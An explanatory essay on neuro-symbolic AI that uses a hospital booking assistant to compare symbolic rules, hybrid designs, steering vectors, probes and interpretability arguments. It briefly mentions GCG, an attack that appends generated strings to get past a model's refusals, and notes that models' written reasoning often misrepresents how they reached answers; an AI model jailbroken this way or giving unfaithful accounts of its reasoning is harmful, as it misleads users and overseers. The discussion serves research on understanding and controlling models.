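# Neuro-symbolic AI: using classical algorithms to understand and steer neural networks

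## What is neuro-symbolic AI?

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In these hybrid systems, a network does part of the work and a classical algorithm does the rest. A classical algorithm is a procedure that people wrote out as steps or rules, such as a search, a logic program or a scheduler. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes a family of frameworks rather than one method. One example, from Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, is the chess program Stockfish, which pairs a network with a tree of allowable moves. A chatbot that runs Python code to do arithmetic probably belongs too, though Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver.

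A hospital might use an assistant to book appointments for patients, who write to it in their own words. A neural network can handle their messages, but the rest of the system determines whether the hospital can find out why a patient waits six weeks and do something about it.

### How a neural network computes and learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function turns negative sums into zero:

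output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Suppose one unit in the assistant scores how soon a patient needs a slot. Its inputs are the weeks since referral (x₁ = 4) and the patient's pain rating (x₂ = 5), its weights are 0.3 and 0.8, and its constant b is −2. The output is 1.2 + 4 − 2 = 3.2.

Suppose the hospital's records give this patient a priority of 4. The training program measures the error with a loss, in this case the squared gap (3.2 − 4)² = 0.64. It then uses calculus to find how the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.364 and 0.88, the constant becomes −1.984, and the output for this patient rises to about 3.87. Training repeats this step over a great many examples, updating all the layers at once.

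Anyone can read that one unit because its inputs have names, but most units in a real network take their inputs from other, unnamed units. The loss scores only the final output, so ordinary training doesn't tie a unit in the middle to one human idea such as urgency. The idea may be spread across thousands of weights, each of which also contributes to other things. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), engineers of current systems design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge, and the result is a dense web of connections "that no human can ...". Access to every weight doesn't solve the problem, because the weights are just numbers without labels.

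### How a symbolic program represents knowledge

A symbol is a named variable with an intended meaning, and a symbolic program consists largely of rules over symbols. The hospital's priority policy might look like this:

```
urgent(P)      if  referral(P) = suspected_cancer
urgent(P)      if  pain(P) ≥ 8
early_slot(P)  if  urgent(P) and not booked(P)
```

The program starts with the facts that patient 17 rated the pain at 9 and has no booking. The second rule matches and adds the fact urgent(17). The third rule then matches and adds early_slot(17). The program can log both steps, so a clerk can trace the early slot back to the pain rating. If the clerk changes the 8 in the second rule to a 7, patients who rated their pain at 7 also become urgent, and nobody else's status changes.

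Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) describe the main notations in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*. Propositional logic represents whole statements that are true or false. First-order logic adds variables, like the P above, so that one rule covers every patient. Fuzzy logic allows any truth value between 0 and 1. It loses some properties of classical logic, but it lets the training procedure described above work through the rules as well. Knowledge graphs store facts as triples, for example (cardiology, is part of, outpatients), and a program draws conclusions by following the links.

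Symbolic programs can't reason about a statement until it has been turned into a fact their rules can use. If a patient writes "my chest has felt funny since Sunday", no rule applies until something does that conversion. Scaraggi and colleagues call this brittleness, and they add that reasoning can become computationally intractable in complex environments. Large programs are also hard to understand as a whole. A program with fifty thousand rules still logs each decision, but no one person can keep all the rules in mind.

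### From expert systems to hybrids

Symbolic methods dominated AI from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. An early success was the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote it in 1955–56. Researchers later built expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. MYCIN used about 450 rules to diagnose blood infections and did as well as some experts. XCON configured VAX computers and cut a job that took up to 90 days to about 90 minutes.

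Then the costs came in. Somebody had to extract every rule from an expert and keep the growing collection consistent, and the programs failed on problems slightly outside their domain. Belle and Marcus trace the difficulty to three things: almost no application comes with a complete formal description, few statements about the world hold without exception, and logic copes badly with sights and sounds. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, the size they use as an illustration, can take 2²⁵⁶ different forms. (One project, Cyc, has gone on writing down common sense by hand since 1984.)

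Neural networks are as old as symbolic AI, but they remained marginal until about 2012, when graphics processors and large data sets made networks with many layers far better at recognising images. Similar gains in speech and translation followed. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026) write in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* that results since 2017 have raised questions about whether hybrids are competitive, especially in language and vision.

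People had been trying to combine the two long before that. In 1994 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's KBANN inserted logical rules into a network, trained it, and then extracted rules from it. The field has had its own workshop since 2005. DeepProbLog, from 2018, is a logic programming language in which a network supplies some of the facts and their probabilities. Interest rose sharply from around 2021, judging by counts of academic papers that Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland gave Scientific American.

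Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) observe in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that symbolic methods are already central to the most advanced language models, which use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers as tools. Developers also use those tools to produce training signals. On that reading, a good part of the industry builds neuro-symbolic hybrids, whether or not it calls them that.

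### Kautz's classification

In a 2020 lecture to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted hybrids by which part contains, feeds or shapes the other. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists five types from the lecture, while *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) lists six and explains that Kautz split one heading in two when he revised his slides. In his notation, square brackets mean that the outer part calls the inner one.

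| Type | Notation | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbolic Neuro Symbolic | Words or other symbols go in and come out; everything between is neural | An ordinary language model |
| 2 | Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program runs the task and calls a network for some judgements | AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program |
| 3 | Neuro; Symbolic | A network turns raw data into symbols and a reasoner works on them | Systems that answer questions about pictures |
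| 4 | Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Symbolic rules shape the training of a network | A network that learns algebra from a symbolic mathematics program's examples |
| 5 | Neuro_Symbolic | Rules become part of the network's loss or weights | Logic Tensor Networks, which turn logical statements into a training loss |
| 6 | Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls a reasoner inside its own computation | None yet, according to Kautz |

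The boundary between types 4 and 5 is unclear. The 2022 review separates rules compiled into the weights from rules compiled into the loss, while Scaraggi and colleagues put both under type 5 and keep type 4 for special training regimes. They also cite several rival taxonomies and conclude that none is generally accepted. Kautz's recent work, described on the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, is about giving language models formal reasoning tools.

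The scheme classifies systems by how their neural and symbolic parts are connected, so it is more useful to engineers than to a hospital manager who wants to know what can be read or changed. Type 1 covers plain language models, which are among the most opaque systems in AI. In types 4 and 5, a person writes readable rules, but training can absorb them into the network's weights, which may leave no rule to consult when the system runs. Marra and colleagues say one advantage of keeping the symbolic part explicit is that people can still inspect the reasoning while the system runs.

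### Performance, understanding and steering

People want hybrids for different reasons, which are often confused with one another. The first is performance. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, told Scientific American that a pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions about objects in a scene, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Her hybrid needed a tenth as many, and it still reached 92% with a hundredth. These figures measure only whether the answers were correct. Similarly, AlphaGo's search helped it beat a Go grandmaster but didn't explain why its network rated one position above another.

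Understanding is a separate aim. Following earlier work, Scaraggi and colleagues define interpretability as how easily a person can understand a model's behaviour, and distinguish it from explainability, the ability to justify an output. A justification can be plausible but false. Many justifications come from separate tools that engineers apply after training, and researchers call these post-hoc explanations. An explanation needs to be faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the output and so predicts how the output will change when the factors it cites change. For example, if the assistant supposedly gave patient 17 an early slot "because of the pain rating", but the patient keeps that slot when the rating is lowered to 2, the explanation was wrong.

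Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for faithful explanations inside the trained network itself, without needing a symbolic component. Hybrid systems instead move part of the computation into a form that people can already read. But as Marra and colleagues point out, a trace of the symbolic part is faithful only to that part and doesn't explain how the network produced the symbols.

Steering means changing or restricting what a model does in a chosen way, during training or in use. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging a behaviour from enforcing it. A penalty during training discourages double bookings, but the network can still trade them off against other objectives, and the penalty doesn't guarantee that the network will avoid them on future requests. An explicit layer can instead check every booking against a specification, a formal statement of what the system must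 or must not do.

A hospital can have understanding or control of an AI assistant without having both. It can ban bookings after 8 p.m. without knowing why the assistant kept offering them. It can also know accurately how a supplier's assistant behaves but have no way to change it. A hybrid that scores higher on a benchmark than the network it replaced may be no easier to understand or control.

### Five places to attach an algorithm

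The assistant starts as a single trained network that reads a patient's message and the calendar, picks a slot, and writes the booking record. Its policy is the mapping it has learned from situations to actions. A classical algorithm could go in at least five places.

The hospital could leave the trained network alone and look for a short program that makes the same choices. This is a form of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits a specification or a set of examples. A computer generates candidate programs, compares their bookings with the network's on thousands of past requests, and keeps the best match. The winner might contain this line:

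```
if missed_before(P) then offer(latest_free_slot)
```

Nobody asked for that; the network learned it from old records. A manager can now read the line and delete it, but the deletion affects patients only if the hospital runs the program in place of the network. As long as the hospital keeps using the network, the program only describes it, and the description may be wrong for requests unlike those in the comparison.

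A second possibility is to build the network from the start so that every decision passes through a few named quantities: urgency, mobility and need for an interpreter. Engineers call the layer that outputs these quantities a concept bottleneck. The network reads the message and outputs, say, an urgency of 0.2, and a simple rule picks the slot from those quantities alone. A nurse who sees 0.2 next to a message about chest pain can change it to 0.9, and the rule picks again. Marra and colleagues note that such corrections can also be used to retrain the model. However, the nurse still can't see how the network arrived at 0.2, and the number labeled "urgency" may actually track something else, such as the length of the message.

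Constrained decoding limits what text a language model can write. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. The hospital's database accepts only records with a patient number, a clinic code from an approved list, a date and a time, in that order. At each step, an algorithm removes every token that would make a valid record impossible, and the model chooses from the rest. Staff can read and edit the required format. If a clinic closes, they can remove its code from the list so that the model can no longer write it. They still can't see why the model chose cardiology, and a valid record can contain the wrong date.

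A valid record can also double-book a doctor. To prevent that, the hospital can place a shield between the assistant and the calendar. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, and engineers compute it from a formal rule and a model of the environment. Here, the rule is that no doctor has overlapping appointments, and the model is the calendar. When the assistant proposes a clash, the shield blocks it or substitutes the nearest free slot. Staff can read the rule and add others, such as a ten-minute gap between patients, without retraining the network. The shield doesn't make the network's preferences any easier to understand. Marra and colleagues also stress that the guarantee depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. For example, if a receptionist takes a booking by phone and forgets to enter it, the shield will let a clashing appointment through.

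The last option takes the choice of slot away from the network altogether. The network only turns messages into structured requests, and a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formal constraints or shows that none exist, computes the timetable. Let xₚₛ be 1 if patient p gets slot s and 0 otherwise, let uₚ be the patient's urgency and let tₛ be the number of days until the slot:

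```
minimise    Σ uₚ · tₛ · xₚₛ      over all patients p and slots s
subject to  Σₛ xₚₛ = 1           each patient gets exactly one slot
            Σₚ xₚₛ ≤ 1           each slot takes at most one patient
```

If two patients have urgencies of 3 and 1, and the open slots are one and five days away, seeing the more urgent patient first gives a total urgency-weighted wait of 3×1 + 1×5 = 8. The other order gives 1×1 + 3×5 = 16, so the solver picks the first. A manager can read the full basis for this choice in three lines, change an urgency weight or add a constraint, and run the solver again. If there are more patients than slots, the solver reports that no timetable exists. But the manager can't read how the network turned each message into a request. If the network recorded "not Tuesday" for someone who had asked for Tuesday, the solver will use that wrong request when it computes the best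 timetable.

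## Why might understanding and steering neural networks need classical algorithms?

The hospital could keep its trained network, study it with mechanistic interpretability, and adjust its internals when it goes wrong. Several researchers doubt that this will work well enough and think classical algorithms are needed. They disagree about whether those algorithms should replace the network, run in the middle of its computation, or help people explain it.

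### Building instead of reverse engineering

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger compared the study of trained networks to an attempt to turn an elephant into a safe vehicle. Someone who owns a broken car can replace the bad parts until it drives safely. Someone who owns a healthy elephant can study how it works and try to make it more predictable. The elephant stands for a trained network, which already performs well. The car stands for a system of modules, probabilistic programs and formal methods, which people understand better but which can do much less. His argument runs roughly like this:

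1. If researchers can fully explain how a network behaves intelligently, fairly simple principles must underlie that behaviour.
2. Classical AI already offers candidates for some of those principles.
3. Nobody has given a reason to expect that finding principles inside a network is easier than building them in on purpose.
4. So if full explanation is possible at all, building from understood parts is probably the better way to get a capable system that people understand.

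Krueger called this hand-wavy, and when questioned he softened the conclusion to "it may be better". He also doubts that networks can be broken down into simple circuits, which is a separate reason for his pessimism about interpretability.

Critics answered that classical AI has the outline of intelligence but lacks the mechanism that produces it, so there is no broken system to repair. They said researchers study networks to learn principles they don't yet have. Krueger replied that this makes interpretability harder too, since researchers would have to use its tools to learn the principles as well as locate them.

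The third premise looks weakest. Researchers can run a trained network, disable parts of it and see what breaks, but they have no general system built by hand to study in the same way. Krueger is right that training a network doesn't reveal its mechanism, and in 2022 he could fairly say that nobody had extracted an algorithm from a large network that would have been harder to write directly. But that describes the state of the field and doesn't establish whether extracting an algorithm is easier than writing one directly.

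Later findings also challenge the first premise. *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (Belinkov, 2025) describes language models that do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", something between memorising answers and following a general rule. A few neurons control the calculation, so researchers can explain a good deal of it. But an engineer would be unlikely to want to build such a mechanism. Researchers therefore seem able to explain a model's behaviour, at least locally, without finding a simple principle behind it.

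Partial explanations can also be useful. Researchers may not need to know how a model chooses between "is" and "was" to get some evidence about whether it is lying. Krueger accepts this in principle but disputes how much evidence a partial explanation provides. His argument therefore applies mainly to people who want to understand the whole system, and much less to those who want a warning that something is wrong.

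### Explanation as program synthesis

Stephen Casper, who also works on interpretability, argued in 2023 that the field needs symbolic methods as research tools. Researchers who study a network's mechanisms repeatedly guess what some part of the network computes and then test the guess. A guess precise enough to test amounts to a small program. Deriving that program from the network's inputs and outputs is program synthesis, and deriving it from the weights is translation between programming languages. Both problems are notoriously hard. Even translation between Python and Java, which people can read, is only partly automatic.

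Guessing by hand eventually stops working because the number of possible rules grows so quickly. With five yes/no facts about each patient, there are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of patient and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible rules for who gets an early slot. A person can find the right rule only because most of the candidates are silly and the sensible ones are short, but nobody knows whether the rules inside a large network are short. Casper concluded that researchers must automate the guessing and should borrow from earlier attempts, including work that turns networks into decision trees or short programs.

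Researchers still need good guesses about how a network works, even when they have good tests for them. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues started with a network of random weights and deleted the ones that hurt performance until the remaining network could do the task. Casper worries that an interpretability researcher who prunes a network in a similar way may find a piece that can do the task in isolation and wrongly conclude that the full network uses that piece to do it.

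Commenters thought Casper had overstated the connection between interpretability and program synthesis. They said that interpretability might need program synthesis but that this was far from obvious, and that in other sciences toy problems solved by hand have often led to theories that work on real ones. Casper answered that six years of work on small circuits had shown no clear trend towards competitive engineering. He also conceded that symbolic methods hadn't scaled either, or been much use for many practical problems, which is the main difficulty with his proposal.

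Casper's diagnosis has held up better than his remedy. In late 2025, Belinkov still complained that interpretability methods concentrate on simple tasks and small models, and he too called for automation. But the automation need not be symbolic. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), a proposal from Oxford, has a language-model agent generate the hypotheses. When a user corrects the target model in ordinary words, the agent hypothesizes which internal components encode the mistake, then picks a tool to locate and change them. If this works, the hypotheses may still look like programs, but a neural network will have written them. Casper's premises support automating the generation of hypotheses, but they don't show that a classical algorithm has to do it.

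### Models that are readable from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her conclusion depends on two premises, that separate explanations of an opaque model are unreliable and that an equally accurate readable model often exists. She suggests that governments could forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs as well.

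Rudin supports the first premise with a dilemma. If an explanation reproduced the original model perfectly, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes the other 10% of cases, and nobody knows which cases those are. Even when an explanation agrees with a model's outputs, it can be wrong about how the model produces them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS might produce the same pattern without using race.

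For the second premise she has a striking comparison. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS, run on data from Broward County in Florida, produced a complete model that fits in three lines:

```
predict arrest within two years
  if  age is 18–20 and sex is male
  or  age is 21–23 and there are 2–3 prior offences
  or  there are more than 3 prior offences
```

The two models have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. CORELS is a classical search algorithm, and it looks for the list of rules that minimises

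error rate + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. If three rules give 33% errors and ten rules give 30%, adding 0.01 per rule brings the totals to 0.36 and 0.40, so the program chooses the three rules. An exhaustive search would take far too long even on a small data set, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most candidates without checking them. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

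Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models elsewhere. Many different models can usually fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy. She calls these models a Rashomon set, and a large and varied set is likely to contain a simple model.

This case is strong when the data are tables of meaningful facts, which is where Rudin says the evidence is strongest. If the hospital only needs to rank patients by age, pain rating and weeks since referral, it should try a rule list before anything else. Her case applies much less to a message such as "my chest has felt funny since Sunday". For images, where simple rules over pixels make no sense, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, such as the head of a particular bird. These are about as accurate as the networks they were derived from, but people can read only the comparison, not the network that measures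 similarity. Her evidence includes no readable model for open-ended language, and the Rashomon argument at best makes it plausible that one exists.

The dilemma about explanations also overlooks that an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. For example, "The assistant ignores the patient's postcode" may be exactly true of a network and let us predict what happens when the postcode changes, even though it doesn't explain how the network handles pain.

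### Correcting an output before it exists

Xiaocong Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, makes the most recent version of the case and the one most directly about control. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, starts from AI agents whose outputs are actions, some of which nobody can undo. The argument goes:

1. Safe use of such agents requires people to inspect and correct a computation before it produces its output.
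2. Post-hoc tools recover readable states only afterwards, and they don't reliably change what the model does.
3. So the model itself must expose readable states that people can change as it runs.

He calls that property generative interpretability. A model has it if each inference pass (the computation that produces one unit of output, such as the next token) goes through several checkpoints that people can read without an external tool to decode them. The rest of the computation must also depend on these checkpoints, so that changing a checkpoint's value necessarily changes what follows. In his example, a customer-service agent handles a refund. The refund amount is a checkpoint, and the company can inspect and replace it before any money moves.

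Yang thinks anything less is inadequate. Readable text at the input and output isn't enough, even when a model writes out its reasoning first. A reviewer can reject that reasoning but can't trace a fault in it to the computation responsible, because it consists of tokens the model has already produced. It also often misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A concept bottleneck exposes only one point in a computation with many steps. Yang also cites a result by Tomaso Poggio that any efficiently computable function breaks down into a graph of simple functions, and infers that several checkpoints are necessary. However, the result doesn't guarantee that people have names for those simple functions.

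Yang also argues against requiring networks to be readable beyond the checkpoints, and the same argument can be made against extending Rudin's position to language models. As a network processes an input, each layer outputs a list of numbers called activations. A concept such as "urgent" often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A layer of 4,000 numbers can have only 4,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with the size of the layer. Researchers call this packing superposition. A model that reserved a separate perpendicular direction for each concept would lose most of its capacity, so Yang wants to require readability only at the checkpoints.

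He admits three obstacles. First, nobody has a symbolic vocabulary as broad as what a language model can talk about. Decades of work on Cyc didn't produce one, and he hopes to merge existing specialised vocabularies instead. Second, existing hybrids mostly follow a fixed workflow for one task, so engineers lack a general method for connecting the parts. Third, someone has to decide which knowledge belongs in the network and which in symbolic rules. Whether two words are near-synonyms is a matter of degree, which suits a network, while whether a line of code obeys the syntax has a yes-or-no answer, which suits rules.

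The second premise runs together the time when engineers build a tool and the time when they use it. Researchers can find a direction after training and then use it in every later computation, before the output appears. The standard method is a steering vector. To make one, researchers record a layer's activations on texts that express a concept and on matched texts that don't, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a layer with two numbers averages (3, 1) on urgent messages and (1, 1) on routine ones. The vector is (2, 0). Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, find their vectors with a more elaborate method but apply them in the same way, after each block of layers:

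new activations = old activations + ε × concept vector

With ε = 0.5, the example adds (1, 0), which makes the model treat the message as more urgent. The model computes probabilities for the next token only after the last block has finished, so post-hoc tools can act before then. Yang's argument therefore has to rest on the claim that these tools don't work reliably.

### A test on missed medical hazards

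Yang bases that claim on one experiment from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether such tools could correct a model that overlooks patients in danger. The experiment used 400 short cases, 144 with a clinical hazard and 256 without. A doctor wrote half, and the other half were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme. Doctors agreed on the right answers.

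The researchers tested two small language models on the cases. Steerling-8B, which has a built-in bottleneck of 33,732 medical concepts, caught 51 of the hazards (35%). Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, caught 65 (45%). The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate hazardous from harmless cases using Qwen's activations. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.982. They concluded that Qwen's activations contain information about most of the hazards it fails to report, and tried to get it to report them by changing those activations.

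| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: correction vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: correction vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
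| Qwen: correction vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the cases the doctor wrote. The correction vector is the average activation on hazards Qwen caught minus the average on those it missed. Basu and colleagues present the versions at layers 22 and 23 as different methods, activation patching and truthfulness steering, but the formulas are the same. They computed the vector from the same cases they then tried to correct, which if anything makes it look more effective than it is. Even so, the best setting left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

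A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to break activations down into a large set of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Here it found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 altered no decisions. The researchers had to train it from scratch on the 400 cases, and on average 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token, which isn't very sparse. They say an autoencoder trained on more text might do better. Changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak to show whether the features are useful.

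The claim that Qwen knows the answers deserves more suspicion than it has received. The reported gap of 53 percentage points subtracts a detection rate of 45.1% from an AUROC of 0.982, which is a different quantity; random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The data also make the probe's task easier, because doctor-written cases make up 132 of the 144 hazards and real messages make up 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that only distinguished doctor-written cases from real messages would score about 0.83. The probe also reaches 0.96 at the first layer, before Qwen has done much with the text, so much of what it detects may be in the wording of the cases.

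*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* states that probes detect correlations, not causes. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) take the stronger view that attempts to read beliefs from a model's internals are too fragile to rely on.

The scoring was also flawed. A program searched the models' answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and counted a hazard as missed if it found none, so it overlooked answers like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rises from 45% to 73%, and its missed hazards fall from 79 to 39. About half of the errors that steering was supposed to correct may not have been errors. Basu and colleagues reply that the flaw affects steered and unsteered answers alike. That is a fair defense of the comparison between them, but it doesn't help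 much if half of the supposed errors were correct answers. Their comparison of the methods also leaves out new false alarms among the harmless cases, so a model that recommended emergency care in every case would score very well in the table above.

The Steerling result also raises a difficulty for Yang's own proposal. Steerling's designers built the bottleneck into the model and gave its concepts names that people can read, yet changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. Yang takes this as evidence that one checkpoint is too few. Basu and colleagues explain the failure differently. Because 99.92% of the concept values were below 0.01, the concepts contributed almost nothing to the later computation, and the information travelled by another path. Ten checkpoints would fail in the same way if information could bypass each of them. Yang's definition requires the computation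 to depend on its checkpoints, but he also wants to leave most of the model unconstrained, and a bypass can form in the unconstrained part.

### What steering can do

Other recent results are much more favorable to post-hoc tools. In a *Science* paper published in February 2026, Beaglehole and colleagues tested hundreds of concepts and found that newer, larger models are easier to steer, and that steering can improve a model's abilities more than ordinary prompting does. They also trained monitors on concept directions, and these detected hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than models that judged the finished text. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that month that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't.

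*From Stories to Features* (2026) is larger still. It covers 1,036 pairs of concepts chosen for their relevance to safety, with about two thousand matched stories for each pair, and six models from three families. The resulting vectors steered the models for almost every pair. They were also tested against GCG, an attack that appends a computer-generated string to a request to get past a model's refusals. Steering suppressed the harmful answers without making the models refuse more harmless requests.

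These results can be reconciled with Basu's. People generally use steering to push a model's text towards a concept, and it succeeds if the text shifts. Basu and colleagues wanted to correct the particular answers that the model got wrong without changing the others, which is much harder to do with one vector. Results also depend on technique. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) calls the existing methods "incredibly brittle" and reports hundreds of concepts that seem impossible to steer until researchers slightly change the tokens and layers from which they extract the vector. A failure at one layer of one small model is therefore weak evidence that steering can't work. But that brittleness is also a concern for engineers who need a correction to keep working.

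It is also unclear how much of steering's success depends on interpretability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* cites AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues on which simple baselines often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Steering may be more useful for testing explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a way to test whether a feature causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it, and Basu's probe shows why that test is needed.

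So Yang is wrong if he means that post-hoc tools can't change a model before it answers, though his claim is more plausible if he means that they can't yet be trusted to make a specific correction. For a refund, a company can set a symbolic checkpoint to exactly $40, while a steering vector makes the model more or less generous by an amount that someone has to find by trial and error. But Yang reports no experiment with a general system of the kind he wants, and steering already works on models that people use. For now, the hospital might do best to leave the model's answer alone and use a probe to flag doubtful cases for a nurse, as Basu and colleagues suggest.

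### Would an equally capable system be any easier to read?

All of this assumes that a more readable alternative to a large network is possible. In 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, argued that it probably isn't. People write about everything, so any system that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 has to represent an enormous amount about the world, whether or not it is a neural network. The difficulty of understanding such a system therefore comes from the subject matter and not from the "giant inscrutable matrices" that people complain about. He added that every generally intelligent system we know of, including the brain, consists of a great many simple connected units. Matrices are the easiest version to study, he argued, because researchers can copy them exactly, pause them and read every number, which they can't do with neurons.

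The argument about size has some mathematical support. Shane Legg proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be roughly that complex, so we shouldn't expect a one-page program to do what a large language model does.

But programmers can still understand and edit parts of a program that is too long to read in full. One commenter imagined a huge team of programmers who write a chatbot entirely in Python, with a chess engine, an algebra package, and a long list of facts that includes "penguins live in Antarctica". No one could read it all, but a programmer could find that line and change "Antarctica" to "Canada", and penguins would start to appear in the program's poems about Canada. A trained network has no such line to edit. Another commenter, who broadly agreed with 1a3orn, similarly complained that superposition and other oddities of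 networks add difficulties beyond those that come from the subject.

The objection does rule out a capable system that one person can understand completely. But some capable systems may still be easier than others to search, edit or audit one question at a time, which is usually what the hospital needs. Nobody has built the Python chatbot, and the history of Cyc suggests that nobody will build it by hand.

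### The same network as a decision tree

It is tempting to think that the problem would go away if someone could translate the network into rules. For one large class of networks they can, exactly, and it doesn't help much. Engineers call the max(0, …) units described earlier ReLUs. Each is off when it outputs zero and on otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. Take two units, the priority unit from the hospital example and another that responds to waits of more than six weeks:

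h₁ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 2)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6)
y = h₁ + 0.5h₂

As before, x₁ is weeks since referral and x₂ is the pain rating. The same network as a decision tree is:

```
if 0.3·x₁ + 0.8·x₂ > 2
    if x₁ > 6   then  y = 0.8·x₁ + 0.8·x₂ − 5
    else              y = 0.3·x₁ + 0.8·x₂ − 2
else
    if x₁ > 6   then  y = 0.5·x₁ − 3
    else              y = 0
```

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind, in which each path records which units are on and each leaf holds a linear formula. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) give procedures for the conversion. (Modern language models also contain attention layers, which multiply activations together, so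 the theorem doesn't cover them as they stand.)

The tree above is readable because it has four leaves and its inputs have names. Each additional unit can double the number of leaves. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units in a closely related type of network can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Twenty units allow about a million leaves, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, many combinations of on and off units can't occur, so the tree may be much smaller, but a network with thousands of inputs still has many combinations that can.

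The tests are also hard to understand. A person can make sense of "x₁ > 6", but in a network that reads text or images, a test compares a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers with a threshold. Writing that test as an if-statement makes it no clearer, because the translation preserves the whole computation. A description has to be short and use variables that mean something to people, and symbolic notation alone provides neither.

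### A complete explanation would be symbolic anyway

Defenders of the symbolic approach can reply that the size objection also applies to interpretability. If researchers fully interpreted the hospital's assistant, they would have a symbolic program, made up of named parts, an account of what each part computes, and rules for how the parts combine, which they could use to predict a booking. Krueger drew a similar conclusion in a follow-up to his elephant comparison. Interpretability researchers try to understand systems that are already capable, while classical engineers start with systems they understand and try to make them capable. He suspects that both groups will meet the same underlying difficulty.

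The theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Icard and Potts have applied to neural networks, makes this idea precise. Let N be the network and H a small symbolic model meant to describe it. H might contain a variable called "urgency", which the researchers match to some of N's activations. They change urgency from low to high in H and make the corresponding change to the activations in N. If both models then produce the same booking, and their results also match for the other variables and combinations, H is a faithful account of N at that level of detail. H can pass this test while leaving out nearly everything about N, which shows how an explanation can be faithful without being a copy. This answers Rudin's dilemma better than a promise of more accurate explanations does.

 

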